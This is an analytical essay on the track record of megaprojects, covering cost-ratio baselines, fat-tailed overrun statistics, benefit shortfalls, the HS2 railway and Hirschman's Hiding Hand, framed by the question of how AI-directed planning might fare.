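# The track record of megaprojects and what it implies for AI-directed action

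## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A megaproject costs roughly a billion dollars or more, lasts for years and involves many organisations. Examples include high-speed railways, dams, airports, Olympic Games, national computer systems, the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Most megaprojects cost more than their promoters forecast, though scholars dispute why. People have planned and directed megaprojects so far, but AI systems can now work through long tasks with little help. This raises the question of how a megaproject would go if AI systems planned and directed it. "AI-directed action" means work that AI systems plan and direct, whether people or machines carry it out.

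One answer is that a planner much better than any human could carry out very large plans. On this view, big plans go wrong largely because the people who make them can't keep track of everything. No engineer can read every drawing, remember every dependency between contracts and redo the schedule each time a delivery slips, so mistakes accumulate where one team's work meets another's. New York's Second Avenue Subway, a three-station line that opened in 2017, is an example. *The New York Case*, by Goldwyn, Levy and Ensari, describes a contractor who could not hang antennas until somebody else had put up the ceiling panels, or connect heat detectors to elevators that were not yet in the stations. The line had ten construction contracts, and a delay in one delayed the next. A planner that could follow all ten at once might have scheduled the work better.

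The opposing answer is that plans made at a distance fail because they miss local facts, whoever makes them. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, a 1985 thesis published as a book in 1987, the anthropologist Suchman compares two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as they come. He can point to the destination at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's, even when it follows a plan. A plan is like a map, which can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller will see it, but someone on the spot still has to match the map to the terrain. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist Scott makes a similar argument about whole societies, with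 cases including Soviet collective farms and forced villages in Tanzania. He says that any planned order leaves out informal practices that the real order depends on. When workers "work to rule", doing only what the written rules require, production can almost stop. Scott calls the missing knowledge *mētis*, which comes only from practical experience.

Neither author claims that large plans always fail. Scott says explicitly that he is not making a blanket case against planning, and argues that a full disaster needs four things together: a society simplified enough to administer, an uncritical faith in rational design, a state willing to force the design through, and a public too weak to resist. Better calculation would do little about the last two. Scott also chose his schemes because they failed, so the book cannot show how often large plans fail. The political theorist Levy (2010), in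 *Letters Department*, highlights a point in Scott's work that helps the optimists. Planners actively rearrange the world until they can understand it, and they often learn much of what they need for their purposes.

Whether Suchman's worry about planning at a distance applies to an AI system therefore depends largely on how quickly local facts reach the system and whether it changes the plan when they do. The worry would apply to a system that fixed ten years of work in advance, however capable it was, but not to one that received hourly reports from a building site and revised its instructions. The Second Avenue tunnel is a small example of why local facts matter. While digging the starter tunnels, the contractor found that the ground on the east side did not match the hard rock in the geotechnical report and did not suit the boring machine. The crew dug the west tunnel first while they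 froze the ground on the east side so that the machine could pass. Thinking harder about the report alone would not have revealed the soft ground. However, the freezing was a small part of the line's $4.6 billion cost, at $6.6 million according to Goldwyn and colleagues.

### Why megaprojects are evidence

Examples like these can illustrate either view, but they can't show how much local surprises matter in general. Measuring that requires many large plans whose makers wrote down what they expected, along with records of what happened. Megaprojects come closer to providing both than almost anything else people do. Promoters have to state a cost, an opening date and some expected use to win money and approval, and the sums are large enough that auditors and reporters follow them afterwards. Urban rail is especially well covered. The Transit Costs Project's *Final Report* (2023), which compares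 what countries pay to build subways, draws on a database of more than 900 projects in 59 countries. Researchers could assemble it because a single line routinely costs billions and attracts its own public debate, whereas road budgets mostly go on hundreds of small jobs whose costs are hard to find.

The evidence has gaps. Projects abandoned before completion have no final cost to compare with the forecast. Most of the well-documented cases are construction projects. All the planners were human, so applying the record to AI systems requires an argument about which human failings those systems would share.

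### One project, several overruns

A *baseline* is the estimate of cost, time or benefit that we compare the outcome with. The *cost ratio* is actual cost divided by estimated cost, adjusted for inflation, so a ratio of 1.5 means 50 percent over budget. The choice of baseline can change the answer severalfold.

In a hypothetical example, a mayor announces a rail tunnel in 2010 at an estimated cost of $2.0 billion. In 2015, with the design further along, the city council commits to building it at an estimated $3.2 billion. In 2017 the city signs the main contract and raises its estimate for the whole project to $4.0 billion. The tunnel opens in 2025 at a total cost of $5.28 billion.

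Each estimate is in the prices of its own year, so we have to convert the final bill before comparing it with any of them. Suppose an index of construction prices stood at 100 in 2010, 115 in 2015, 120 in 2017 and 132 in 2021, the midpoint of construction. A common shortcut, which Goldwyn and colleagues use for the Second Avenue Subway, treats all the money as spent at the midpoint. In 2015 prices the tunnel then cost 5.28 × 115 ÷ 132, or $4.6 billion. The same calculation for the other years gives the following.

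| Baseline | Estimate | Actual cost in that year's prices | Cost ratio | Ratio with inflation left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First public figure, 2010 | $2.0 billion | $4.0 billion | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| Investment decision, 2015 | $3.2 billion | $4.6 billion | 1.44 | 1.65 |
| Signed contract, 2017 | $4.0 billion | $4.8 billion | 1.20 | 1.32 |

An opponent of the tunnel can truthfully report an overrun of 164 percent, and the contractor one of 20 percent. The sensible default is the middle row, which measures from the *final investment decision*, the moment when those in charge commit to build. The estimate they have then is the one that persuaded them. The mayor's earlier figure described little more than a sketch. By the time of the contract, much of the cost growth had already happened and the city could no longer easily walk away.

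Even a carefully chosen date does not help if the project itself has changed. A 1999 planning study estimated that a Second Avenue line from 63rd Street to 125th Street would cost $3.88 billion, excluding design and management. The 2007 estimate was $3.883 billion for a line that stopped at 96th Street. Comparing only the totals would suggest that the cost had not risen, even though the later estimate covered a shorter line.

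The *benefit shortfall* is the amount by which actual use, revenue or other benefit falls below the forecast, which serves as the baseline. If the council approved the invented tunnel on a forecast of 100,000 passengers a day and 70,000 turn up, the shortfall is 30 percent. Forecasts of use also change during planning, so the US Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which helps pay for new lines, has compared results with the estimates made at several stages, from early studies of alternatives to the final grant agreement.

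### Three ways a plan can hold

When people say a plan worked, they may mean that it met its forecast, that it reached its goal but cost more than forecast, or that it proved worth doing. A project can pass any of these tests and fail another.

A project has separate forecasts for cost, time and benefit, and it can meet one while missing another. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the US Congress's auditor, describes two transit projects whose sponsors reported capital costs 14 and 9 percent below prediction. Ridership on both was about 30 percent below forecast. Part of the savings came from unexpectedly low bids and unspent money that had been set aside for surprises, rather than from good planning.

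The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France reached its goal but did badly on the other two counts. Eurotunnel, the owner, had told investors that 10 percent would be a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014), Flyvbjerg, a leading scholar of megaprojects, reports that construction ran 80 percent over budget in real terms, a cost ratio of 1.8, and that revenues were half the forecast. The train service is fast and convenient, but Flyvbjerg calls the tunnel a financial failure as well as a technological success. He reports a return on the investment of minus 14.5 percent and a loss to the British economy of $17.8 billion.

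The Second Avenue Subway opened two and a half years later than promised in the 2007 funding agreement, and per kilometre it is the most expensive subway in the world. But before the pandemic it carried close to 200,000 riders each weekday, against a forecast of 202,000. Goldwyn and colleagues calculate a projected cost of about $23,000 per daily rider, compared with $83,000 for a subway extension in Los Angeles and $50,000 for a light rail line near Seattle. By this measure, it looks like a better investment than cheaper lines that fewer people use. Conversely, the FTA points out that a project can have an accurate cost estimate or ridership forecast and still be a poor investment.

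The test that matters depends on who is judging. A government at war may care only whether the project reaches its goal, while a lender wants the forecast to be right. The hardest test to settle is whether the project was worth doing, because the answer depends on whose gains and losses are counted. The Soviet and Tanzanian schemes that Scott describes, for example, failed the people they were supposed to help before they failed their designers.

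### Overruns and high prices

New York's Second Avenue Subway is notorious for its cost, but its forecast was also very high, and the overrun was modest. The estimate was $3.883 billion in 2007 and $4.347 billion in 2008, and the final cost was $4.601 billion. In nominal dollars, that is 18 percent above the 2007 estimate and 6 percent above the 2008 one. Subways in Italy and Sweden cost about a tenth as much per kilometre.

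The Transit Costs Project has tried to work out where the difference comes from. Its researchers built a composite low-cost case, mainly from Italy, Istanbul and Sweden, and split New York's premium into five factors that multiply:

- *Stations, 2.06.* The station digs were two or more times as long as the platforms, against 3 to 20 percent longer in the comparison cities, and deep mining added to the expense. Together these tripled the cost of stations. Stations made up 77 percent of construction costs, so at a third of the price they would have taken 26 of every 100 dollars instead of 77, and the whole job would have cost about 49.
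- *Systems and finishes, 1.35.* Each station had its own design, with different numbers of exits and elevators, and even two escalator contractors between the three of them.
- *Labour, 1.5.* In Sweden labour takes roughly $25 of every $100 of construction. In the American Northeast it takes about half. If the other $75 stays the same, labour must rise to $75 as well, and the total to $150.
- *Procurement, 1.85.* Agencies pushed risk onto contractors, who bid higher in return, and the public also paid for red tape and for workers who stood idle during delays.
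- *Design and management, 1.2.* Outside firms' fees came to 21 percent on top of the construction contracts, where 7 or 8 percent is usual in the comparison cities.

The product is about 9.3. The researchers are confident only that it lies between 8 and 12, because the labour factor alone could be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7.

New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which built the line, instead attributes its costs to heavy ridership, the city's density and high wages. It says it carries 40 percent of all public transit riders in the United States and so needs large stations. This is partly right, but heavy ridership explains long platforms better than it explains digs twice as long as the platforms, and the Transit Costs Project attributes at most a quarter of the labour difference to pay. One of the project's own researchers, Alon Levy, argues in Pedestrian Observations' *Project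 Delivery and Overengineering are the Same Problem* (2026) that oversized design and bad procurement have intertwined causes, and that the two appeared together in London. If so, the five factors still describe the costs, but a city could not expect to remove them one at a time.

Almost none of this premium counts as an overrun, because the 2007 estimate already included it. The cost ratio measures how accurate a forecast was, so a planner can bring it down to 1.0 by asking for enough money. A line of the same length budgeted at the usual Italian price could cost twice its budget and still come to about a fifth of what New York paid. Judging a planner, human or AI, therefore requires comparing the final cost with both the planner's own forecast and what others have paid for similar projects.

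## Looking up how often similar projects overran, and by how much

Before work starts, the only way to test a forecast against experience is to look up how forecasts for similar projects turned out. The largest comparison is in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), by a group based mainly at the University of Oxford. The paper compares estimated and actual costs for 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries, worth $4.97 trillion in 2025 prices. It counts from the final investment decision and removes inflation, so its figures are cost ratios in the sense used above.

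The group collected its data from project owners' accounts and from public records such as auditors' reports and academic studies. It left out newspaper articles, interviews and questionnaires, which it considers too error-prone. It also left out any project type with fewer than ten projects. The group wrote the paper mainly to test whether projects built from repeated standard units go better than others, but anyone judging a plan can use its table. Eleven of the 23 types appear below.

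| Project type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Share with a ratio above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Mining | 886 | 1.27 | 17% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 300 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% |
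| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% |

A city planning a railway can look up how far earlier railways exceeded their forecast costs. The average overrun was 39 percent, but it is often more useful to know that more than one in four overran by more than 50 percent.

### Why the average misleads

Hydroelectric dams and IT projects have almost the same mean ratio of actual to estimated cost. Dams were twice as likely to cost more than one and a half times their estimate, but the IT projects that did so overran by far more, which raised the IT average to about the same level.

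*The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2026) examines the same 23 project types more closely and concludes that extreme cases account for most of the risk. According to Percival's newsletter summary of the article, only about 41 percent of the IT projects went over budget, compared with 97 percent of nuclear power projects and every Olympics. But the IT projects with a cost ratio above 1.5 overran by 453 percent on average, a ratio of 5.53.

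We can calculate from these figures that the other 82 percent of IT projects cost 12 percent less than forecast on average. The bad cases make up 18.26 percent of the total, so they contribute 0.1826 × 5.53, or 1.01, to the mean ratio of 1.73. The other projects contribute the remaining 0.72, so their average ratio is 0.88. A sponsor who budgeted 1.73 times the estimate for every project would have set aside about twice what the ordinary projects needed on average, and less than a third of what the bad ones needed.

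IT projects also affect the averages for the whole sample. Across all 23 types, 51 percent of projects exceeded their estimates and the mean ratio was about 1.5. Without IT, about 60 percent exceeded their estimates, but the mean ratio falls to 1.3.

### How fast the extremes thin out

A distribution like this has a *fat tail*, which means that extreme outcomes are far more common than in a bell curve. If cost ratios followed a bell curve centred on 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, about one project in 44 would cost more than 1.5 times its estimate, and fewer than one in a quadrillion would cost more than three times its estimate. But Flyvbjerg lists overruns of 220 percent for Boston's Big Dig, a highway tunnel project, and 1,400 percent for the Sydney Opera House, which are ratios of 3.2 and 15.

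The Oxford group found that a Pareto distribution fitted the upper tails best. An earlier study, *The empirical reality of IT project cost overruns* (2022), had already found a tail of this general kind, known as a power law, in 5,392 IT projects. The formula is

P(X > x) = (m/x)^α, for x above m.

Here X is the cost ratio, m is the threshold where the tail begins, and α (alpha) is the *tail exponent*, which sets how fast extreme outcomes thin out. At the threshold itself the probability is 1, so the formula describes only projects that are already in the tail. To find what share of the projects beyond some level x also exceed 2x, divide one probability by the other:

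P(X > 2x) ÷ P(X > x) = (m/2x)^α ÷ (m/x)^α = 2^(−α).

Both m and x cancel, so the share is the same whatever ratio we start from. With an α of 1 it is 50 percent, and with an α of 3 it is 12.5 percent. The difference grows quickly with each doubling, as we can see from a thousand hypothetical projects that have all passed a ratio of 1.5.

| Cost ratio above | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
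| 1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| 6 | 250 | 63 | 16 |
| 12 | 125 | 16 | 2 |

Percival gives the IT estimate as 0.92. If that is right, 53 percent of the IT projects that reach any given level in the tail go on to pass twice that level. An IT project that has already reached three times its estimated cost would then have roughly even odds of reaching six times.

### What an infinite mean does and does not mean

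When α is above 1, the average ratio among projects in the tail is mα/(α − 1), where m is the threshold. The average is 1.5 times the threshold when α is 3, twice when α is 2, and 11 times when α is 1.1. When α is 1 or below, the theoretical mean is infinite. The Oxford group reports that IT is the only one of the 23 types with an α that low, and describes its risk as infinite and unpredictable.

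A mean can be infinite even when every result is finite, as spending on software must be. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the simple example of dividing 1 by a random number between 0 and 1. The results follow the Pareto formula with m and α both equal to 1, and half of them are below 2. Results between 2 and 4 are half as common as results between 1 and 2, but twice as large, so they add just as much to the mean. So do results between 4 and 8, between 8 and 16, and so on without end, which makes the mean infinite. With an α of 3, each range adds only a quarter as much as the one before it, so the mean is finite.

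A real sample has a finite average because it contains a finite number of projects. The IT mean of 1.73 describes the 5,360 projects behind it well, but it is unreliable for predicting the cost of the next batch. At an α of 1, doubling the number of projects in the tail raises their typical average by about 0.7 times the threshold, because a larger sample usually contains more extreme cases. The average therefore tends to rise as projects are added, and one enormous failure can move it noticeably.

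In practice, sponsors cancel projects or run out of money, so overruns must have a ceiling. Chen and Wang accept that a ceiling makes the mean finite, but warn that the results can then vary or mislead. The forecast depends heavily on where the ceiling is, which nobody knows. With a threshold of 1.5 and an α of 1, for example, a ceiling of 12 times the estimate gives an average of 4.6 for projects in the tail, while a ceiling of 100 times gives 7.8.

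Whether α is just above or just below 1 deserves less weight than it usually gets. Chen and Wang give a rule of thumb for one standard way of estimating α, which is to use only the top 1 to 5 percent of cases. For IT that would be at most 268 projects, and the standard error on an estimate of 0.92 would be about 0.06, so a true value slightly above 1 would be hard to rule out. Such a value would also make little practical difference. At an α of 1.05 the mean is finite, but it is 21 times the threshold, and sample averages approach it very slowly.

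The finding also does not apply to every large project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* gives an α above 1, and so a finite mean, for each of the 18 project types other than IT, including railways and bridges. The α for all 19 types together is 0.97, but more than half of the projects in that pool are IT.

### Testing the famous summaries

In the 2026 comparison, 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or 51 percent, cost more than their estimates. Popular accounts of this research give higher figures. In 2014 Flyvbjerg wrote that nine out of ten megaprojects have cost overruns, and stated an "iron law of megaprojects": "Over budget, over time, over and over again." *How Big Things Get Done*, a 2023 book by Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner, draws on a database of more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, the book finds that 91.5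 percent of projects go over budget, over schedule or both.

The 51 and 91.5 percent figures are compatible because the first is the share of projects that went over budget, and the second is the share that went over budget, finished late, or both. In an interview clip from Mind Tools (2023), Gardner says that just under half of projects come in on budget, 8.5 percent on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent on budget, on time and with the promised benefits. Saying that "91.5 percent of projects go over budget" therefore nearly doubles the measured rate. In the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026), Budzier gives almost the same shares, 50, 8 and 0.5 percent, for a larger set of more than 22,000 projects.

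The "nine out of ten" figure is harder to reconcile with the new data because it is about cost alone. Differences between the samples explain part of the gap. The 2014 paper is about megaprojects, and the same share appears in a 2002 study of transport projects. IT and roads make up two thirds of the 2026 sample, and most of the IT projects met their budgets. But even without IT, only about 60 percent of projects went over budget. Size may explain some of the remaining gap, since the average project in the 2026 sample cost about $450 million, well short of a billion.

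If cost forecasts were too high as often as too low, half of all projects would still go over budget, some by only 1 percent. If schedule forecasts were equally unbiased and their errors were unrelated to cost errors, three quarters of projects would miss at least one of the two targets. If the same were true of benefits, one in eight would meet all three. So the 51 percent that went over budget is about what unbiased forecasting would produce, and the 91.5 percent that missed budget or schedule is less alarming than it looks. The 0.5 percent that met all three targets is still very poor, at one twenty-fifth of the unbiased rate. The mean ratios are also bad, because overruns are much larger than savings.

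The claim that only one megaproject in a thousand succeeds comes from a calculation in the 2014 paper. It multiplies the chances of a project being on budget, on schedule and on benefits, each about one in ten, to get 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This is valid only if the three outcomes are independent, and they aren't. A late project has to pay its staff and lenders for longer, and the same paper reports that each extra year of building is associated with another 4.64 percentage points of cost overrun. The true success rate could be as high as one in ten, if the same well-run tenth of projects met all three targets, but we can't calculate it from the three separate chances alone.

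Flyvbjerg offers the calculation as an illustration and adds that chances of two in ten would give eight successes in a thousand. The measured share of 0.5 percent, or five in a thousand, falls between the two results. The closeness is partly luck, since about half the projects in the database met their budgets, rather than the one or two in ten that the calculation assumes.

### A check from Sweden

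*Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) argues that whether the iron law holds depends on which estimate we compare the final cost with. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, compared final costs with estimates for all 276 projects in the national programme that finished between 2004 and 2022. Against the estimate at the government's final go-ahead, the average overrun was 4 percent, for roads and railways alike, and the median was 1 percent. The Oxford means are 15 percent for roads and 39 percent for rail. Because Eliasson covered every finished project, the result does not depend on which owners were willing to share their records.

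Much of the growth happened before the go-ahead. In a partly overlapping set of projects, estimates rose by almost 60 percent on average between a project's first appearance in the national plan and that decision. For half of the projects, the estimate rose by 20 percent or less, so here too a minority of very large increases pulled up the average. These figures understate the growth in real terms because Eliasson adjusts them with a construction cost index that has risen faster than general inflation.

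The fairer baseline depends on when Sweden actually commits to a project. The government can formally drop a project at several stages, but it rarely cancels one that has entered the plan. If the first listing is effectively the decision to build, then the 4 percent figure makes Swedish forecasting look much better than it was. The same doubt applies to the Oxford data, which also start from the formal investment decision.

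Overruns can also differ widely within one type of project. Among the road studies that Eliasson reviews, one found an average overrun of 8 percent in Norway and another found 135 percent for roads funded by US development aid. The studies may use different baselines, but a planner in either setting would learn little from a worldwide average of 15 percent. Records from the same country or client are a better guide when there are enough of them.

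### How far to trust the Oxford database

The Oxford group warns that the true record may be worse than its sample shows, because organisations that keep good records and share them with researchers tend to be better managed than average. The sample could also be biased the other way, because some of the data come from auditors, who have more reason to investigate a project in trouble. The group compared results from different kinds of source and found that the pattern held. That check also matters for the fat tails, since mixing precise records with erratic ones can create a fat tail that no single source contains. The group also tested whether project size, duration or completion year could explain the tails, and concluded that they could not.

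Several rows of the table rest on very few cases. The solar figure of 2 percent is one project out of 41, and the true rate could plausibly be as high as 13 percent. The Olympic figure is 16 Games out of 21. Estimates of α are even less reliable for such small groups, because the top 5 percent of 21 Games is just one. Only 141 of the 11,011 projects are Chinese, so the table is also weak evidence about China, which has built a great deal in recent decades.

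Outsiders can't easily check these figures because much of the database is not public. They can't see how the group classified borderline projects or which estimate it treated as the one made at the investment decision. Budzier also runs Oxford Global Projects, a firm that advises governments on major programmes, and so has a commercial interest in the subject. This doesn't justify dismissing the figures, but it makes independent data more valuable. The group itself asks other researchers to repeat its 2026 test with their own data.

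An outside study gives some support to the ranking for energy. It covered 662 energy projects in 83 countries and found an average overrun of 40 percent, according to ScienceDaily's *Investment risk for energy infrastructure construction is highest for nuclear power plants* (2025). Nuclear power plants were the riskiest to build and solar the least risky, as in the Oxford table.

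## Checking the schedule and the promised benefits

A project can exceed its budget and still be a good investment if people use it more than its planners forecast. In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy*, Flyvbjerg and Bester (2021) tested how often extra benefits make up for extra costs. They collected records of 2,062 public investments in 104 countries from 1927 to 2013. They calculated cost ratios on the same basis as the Oxford comparison. For benefits, they divided actual use by forecast use, usually in the first year of operation, so a ratio of 0.66 means that benefits fell 34 percent short of the forecast.

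| Type | Mean cost ratio | Projects with cost data | Mean benefit ratio | Projects with benefit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dams | 1.96 | 243 | 0.89 | 84 |
| Bus rapid transit | 1.41 | 6 | 0.42 | 4 |
| Rail | 1.40 | 264 | 0.66 | 74 |
| Tunnels | 1.36 | 48 | 0.81 | 23 |
| Power plants | 1.36 | 100 | 0.94 | 23 |
| Buildings | 1.36 | 24 | 0.99 | 20 |
| Bridges | 1.32 | 49 | 0.96 | 26 |
| Roads | 1.24 | 869 | 0.96 | 532 |

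No type of project beat its benefit forecast on average, so higher use did not offset the overruns. Roads, bridges and buildings were used almost as much as planners expected, but rail projects attracted a third fewer passengers than forecast.

Planners usually divide the value of a project's benefits by its cost to get a *benefit-cost ratio*. A ratio above 1 means the project is worth more than it costs. Suppose a railway wins approval with a ratio of 2.0 and then performs like the average railway in the table. Its real ratio is 2.0 × 0.66 ÷ 1.40, or 0.94, so it should not have gone ahead. An average road with the same promised ratio would end up at 1.55 and still be worth building. Flyvbjerg and Bester conclude that forecasts overstate the ratio by roughly 50 to 200 percent, depending on the type of project. Dividing the columns of their table gives 112 percent for rail but only 29 percent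 for roads, which make up more than half of the projects with cost data. Their range therefore makes the typical forecast look worse than it was.

Only 786 projects have benefit data, and two thirds of those are roads. Only 327 have both cost and benefit data, so the two halves of the table mostly describe different projects, although Flyvbjerg and Bester got similar results when they repeated their tests on the 327. Use can also grow after the first year, but they argue that projects that start below forecast tend to stay there. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, for example, its trains carried 45 percent of the passengers forecast for the first year. However, records for later years are rare.

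Some projects went over budget but were still better investments than their planners had promised. The Great Belt toll bridge in Denmark cost 45 percent more than forecast, but its benefits were 90 percent higher than forecast. A light rail line between Karlsruhe and Bretten in Germany cost 78 percent more than forecast, and its benefits were 158 percent higher. In four out of five cases, however, extra benefits did not make up for the extra cost.

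### High Speed Two

Britain's High Speed Two (HS2) is a railway under construction between London and Birmingham. The Department for Transport pays for it, and a public company, HS2 Ltd, builds it. The original plan continued north to Manchester and Leeds, but the government cancelled that part in 2023. *High Speed Two reset* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, puts the cost of the remaining line at £87.7 billion to £102.7 billion.

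These totals mix past spending in the prices of the day with future spending in 2025 prices. In 2019 prices, the range is £70.9 billion to £82.2 billion. When the government told HS2 Ltd to go ahead with construction in 2020, the estimate was £35 billion to £45 billion. If the new estimate holds, the cost ratio will be between 1.8 and 2.0, which would put HS2 in the worst quarter of railways in the Oxford data.

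HS2 Ltd attributes 34 percent of the increase to inflation, 32 percent to underestimation, 23 percent to inefficient work and 11 percent to changes in scope. The National Audit Office has not audited this split. "Changes in scope" is HS2 Ltd's generous label for necessary work that the original plan left out. If we count that work as underestimation and exclude inflation, about two thirds of the remaining increase came from an estimate that was too low from the start, and one third from poor execution. The company's chief executive concluded in March 2025 that construction had begun too soon.

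Measured by the money still to be spent, the line is hardly closer to completion than it was in 2020. By September 2025 it had cost £40.9 billion, and finishing it was expected to cost another £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion. The official cost range is given in both 2019 and 2025 prices, which implies that prices rose by about 32 percent between those years. The remaining bill is therefore about £35 billion to £47 billion in 2019 prices, almost the same as the 2020 estimate for the whole line.

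In 2020 the Department expected the full line to open between 2031 and 2036. It now expects the line to open between May 2040 and December 2043, which officials describe as a delay of three to 13 years. The lower figure is the gap between the latest old date and the earliest new one, and the higher figure is the gap between the earliest old date and the latest new one. The delay is about nine years if we compare the two earliest dates, and about seven if we compare the two latest. Some trains may run from 2036, but only as far as Old Oak Common in west London, so passengers would have to change there to reach central London.

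To save time and money, the government has also cut HS2's planned top speed from 360 km/h to 320 km/h. HS2 Ltd expects this and a simpler signalling system to save between £1 billion and £2.5 billion and to bring the opening forward by at least a year. Slower journeys will reduce the benefits to passengers by about £1.3 billion. If the savings are only £1 billion, the lost benefits will exceed them unless the earlier opening makes up the difference. The tunnels and viaducts will still meet the 360 km/h specification because builders have already started on them.

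Cancelling the northern section reduced the benefits of the part that remains. HS2 trains will have to continue beyond Birmingham on the existing main line, where the platforms are too short for the planned 400-metre trains. A 200-metre train would fit but carry fewer passengers than the trains that run there today. The Department hopes to decide by 2028 whether to order longer trains. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs that examines government spending, planned to ask whether such changes trade long-term benefits for short-term savings at a hearing on 14 September, part of its inquiry *Delivering HS2 and Euston* (2026).

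The northern section may still be built. In January 2026 the government decided to keep some of the land for a future line between Birmingham and Manchester. In November, *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link* (Vickers, 2026) reported on plans to revive the route under Andy Burnham, the new prime minister, who had opposed the cancellation. A revival could raise the value of the southern section, since in 2020 the Department calculated a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5 for the full network and 1.2 for London to Birmingham alone. But it would also rely on another large forecast from the same government. The Public Accounts Committee has already warned of a "clear risk" that Northern Powerhouse Rail, a separate scheme to link northern cities, will exceed its £45 billion cap (*Northern Rail Project risks repeating costly HS2 failures, MPs warn*, Morning Star, 2026).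 *Northern Powerhouse Rail risks becoming 'another HS2', MPs warn* (Young, 2026) reports that the scheme has no detailed design after 12 years.

### One railway, two benefit-cost ratios

In May 2026 the Department for Transport's *High Speed 2 (HS2) Phase 1* (2026) estimated that the line's benefit-cost ratio would have been 0.3 to 0.4 if the Department had known today's costs in 2020. That is 30 to 40 pence of benefits for each pound spent. The ratio for finishing the line now is probably above 1.5, and the National Audit Office gives the Department's full range as 1.5 to 6.4.

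Both scores can be right, because one is about starting the railway and the other is about finishing it. The score for finishing leaves out money already spent, since no decision can recover it. If the project were cancelled, HS2 Ltd would have to make the sites safe and compensate its contractors. Finishing avoids that expense, so the Department subtracts it from the cost of finishing.

Suppose a city approves a bridge at an estimated cost of $4 billion and expects $6 billion in benefits, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. The benefits forecast is correct, but the bridge will cost $10 billion, so the true ratio is 0.6. The city discovers this after spending $5 billion. It can spend another $5 billion to finish the bridge, or pay $2 billion to remove the half-built piers and settle with the contractors. Finishing costs only $3 billion more than cancelling and brings $6 billion in benefits, so the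 ratio for finishing is 2.0.

| Already spent | Left to spend | Cost of cancelling | Ratio for finishing | Overall loss if finished | Overall loss if cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 billion | $0 | 0.6 | $4 billion | $0 |
| $3 billion | $7 billion | $1 billion | 1.0 | $4 billion | $4 billion |
| $5 billion | $5 billion | $2 billion | 2.0 | $4 billion | $7 billion |
| $7 billion | $3 billion | $2 billion | 6.0 | $4 billion | $9 billion |

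Finishing the bridge loses the city $4 billion no matter when it learns the truth, so the bridge is never a good project. But from the third row onwards, cancelling it would lose even more. The Public Accounts Committee could therefore call HS2 very poor value in 2024, counting its whole cost, without implying that the government should stop building it.

A very high ratio for finishing deserves little weight. In the last row, raising the cost of cancelling from $2 billion to $2.5 billion would double the ratio from 6 to 12, although cancelling would lose only $0.5 billion more. HS2's ratio has a similar problem. HS2 Ltd estimated the cost of cancelling at around £11 billion in 2023 and now puts it at £33 billion to £58 billion, which overlaps with the £46.8 billion to £61.7 billion needed to finish, so the difference between the two is very uncertain. The Department also added an allowance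 for optimism to its estimate for cancelling. Such an allowance is a precaution when it raises the cost of building, but here it makes finishing look better. The Department says the government relied only on the ratio being above 1.5, which is more defensible.

The estimate of the remaining cost matters more. If the city in the example has spent $5 billion and needs another $10 billion to finish, rather than another $5 billion, the ratio for finishing falls to 6 ÷ (10 − 2), or 0.75, and the city should stop. The calculation correctly leaves out past spending, but past errors in estimating costs are still evidence of how reliable the next estimate is. HS2 passed a similar test in 2020 with a ratio of 1.2, before its costs doubled, and the National Audit Office says the latest figures are still highly uncertain. HS2 Ltd does not expect to have a firm baseline until spring 2027.

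These rules also give promoters a reason to start early. A promoter who admitted at the outset that the bridge would cost $10 billion would not get to build it, but one who quoted $4 billion and revealed the rest after spending $5 billion would. Starting with work that is expensive to undo would help the promoter further, because a higher cost of cancelling counts in favour of finishing. An honest mistake about the cost has the same effect. A sponsor can protect itself by completing the design and testing the estimate before it pays for anything irreversible. Publishing the score for the whole project alongside the score for finishing it, as the Department did, at least keeps the original mistake visible.

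### The Hiding Hand

Some people think it is good that projects start this way. *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (Flyvbjerg, 2016) quotes Willie Brown, a former mayor of San Francisco, defending a transit terminal that was about $300 million over budget: "If people knew the real cost from the start, nothing would ever be approved." *The Principle of the Hiding Hand*, by the economist Hirschman (1967), had made a more hopeful version of the argument. Hirschman thought that people underestimate both how hard a project will be and how inventive they will be in response. If they foresaw only the difficulties, they would never begin, so it helps that a kind of "hiding hand" conceals them.

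Hirschman's best-known example is the Karnaphuli paper mill in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to make paper from local bamboo. A few years later, the bamboo that provided about 85 percent of its supply flowered and died, as it does only once every 50 to 70 years. The managers imported pulp, brought bamboo from other regions, used timber and looked for faster-growing species. The mill survived with a wider range of raw materials, and Hirschman argued that nobody would have built it if they had foreseen the problem. He knew that some projects end in bankruptcy, but claimed that people "typically" take on new tasks because they look easier than they are.

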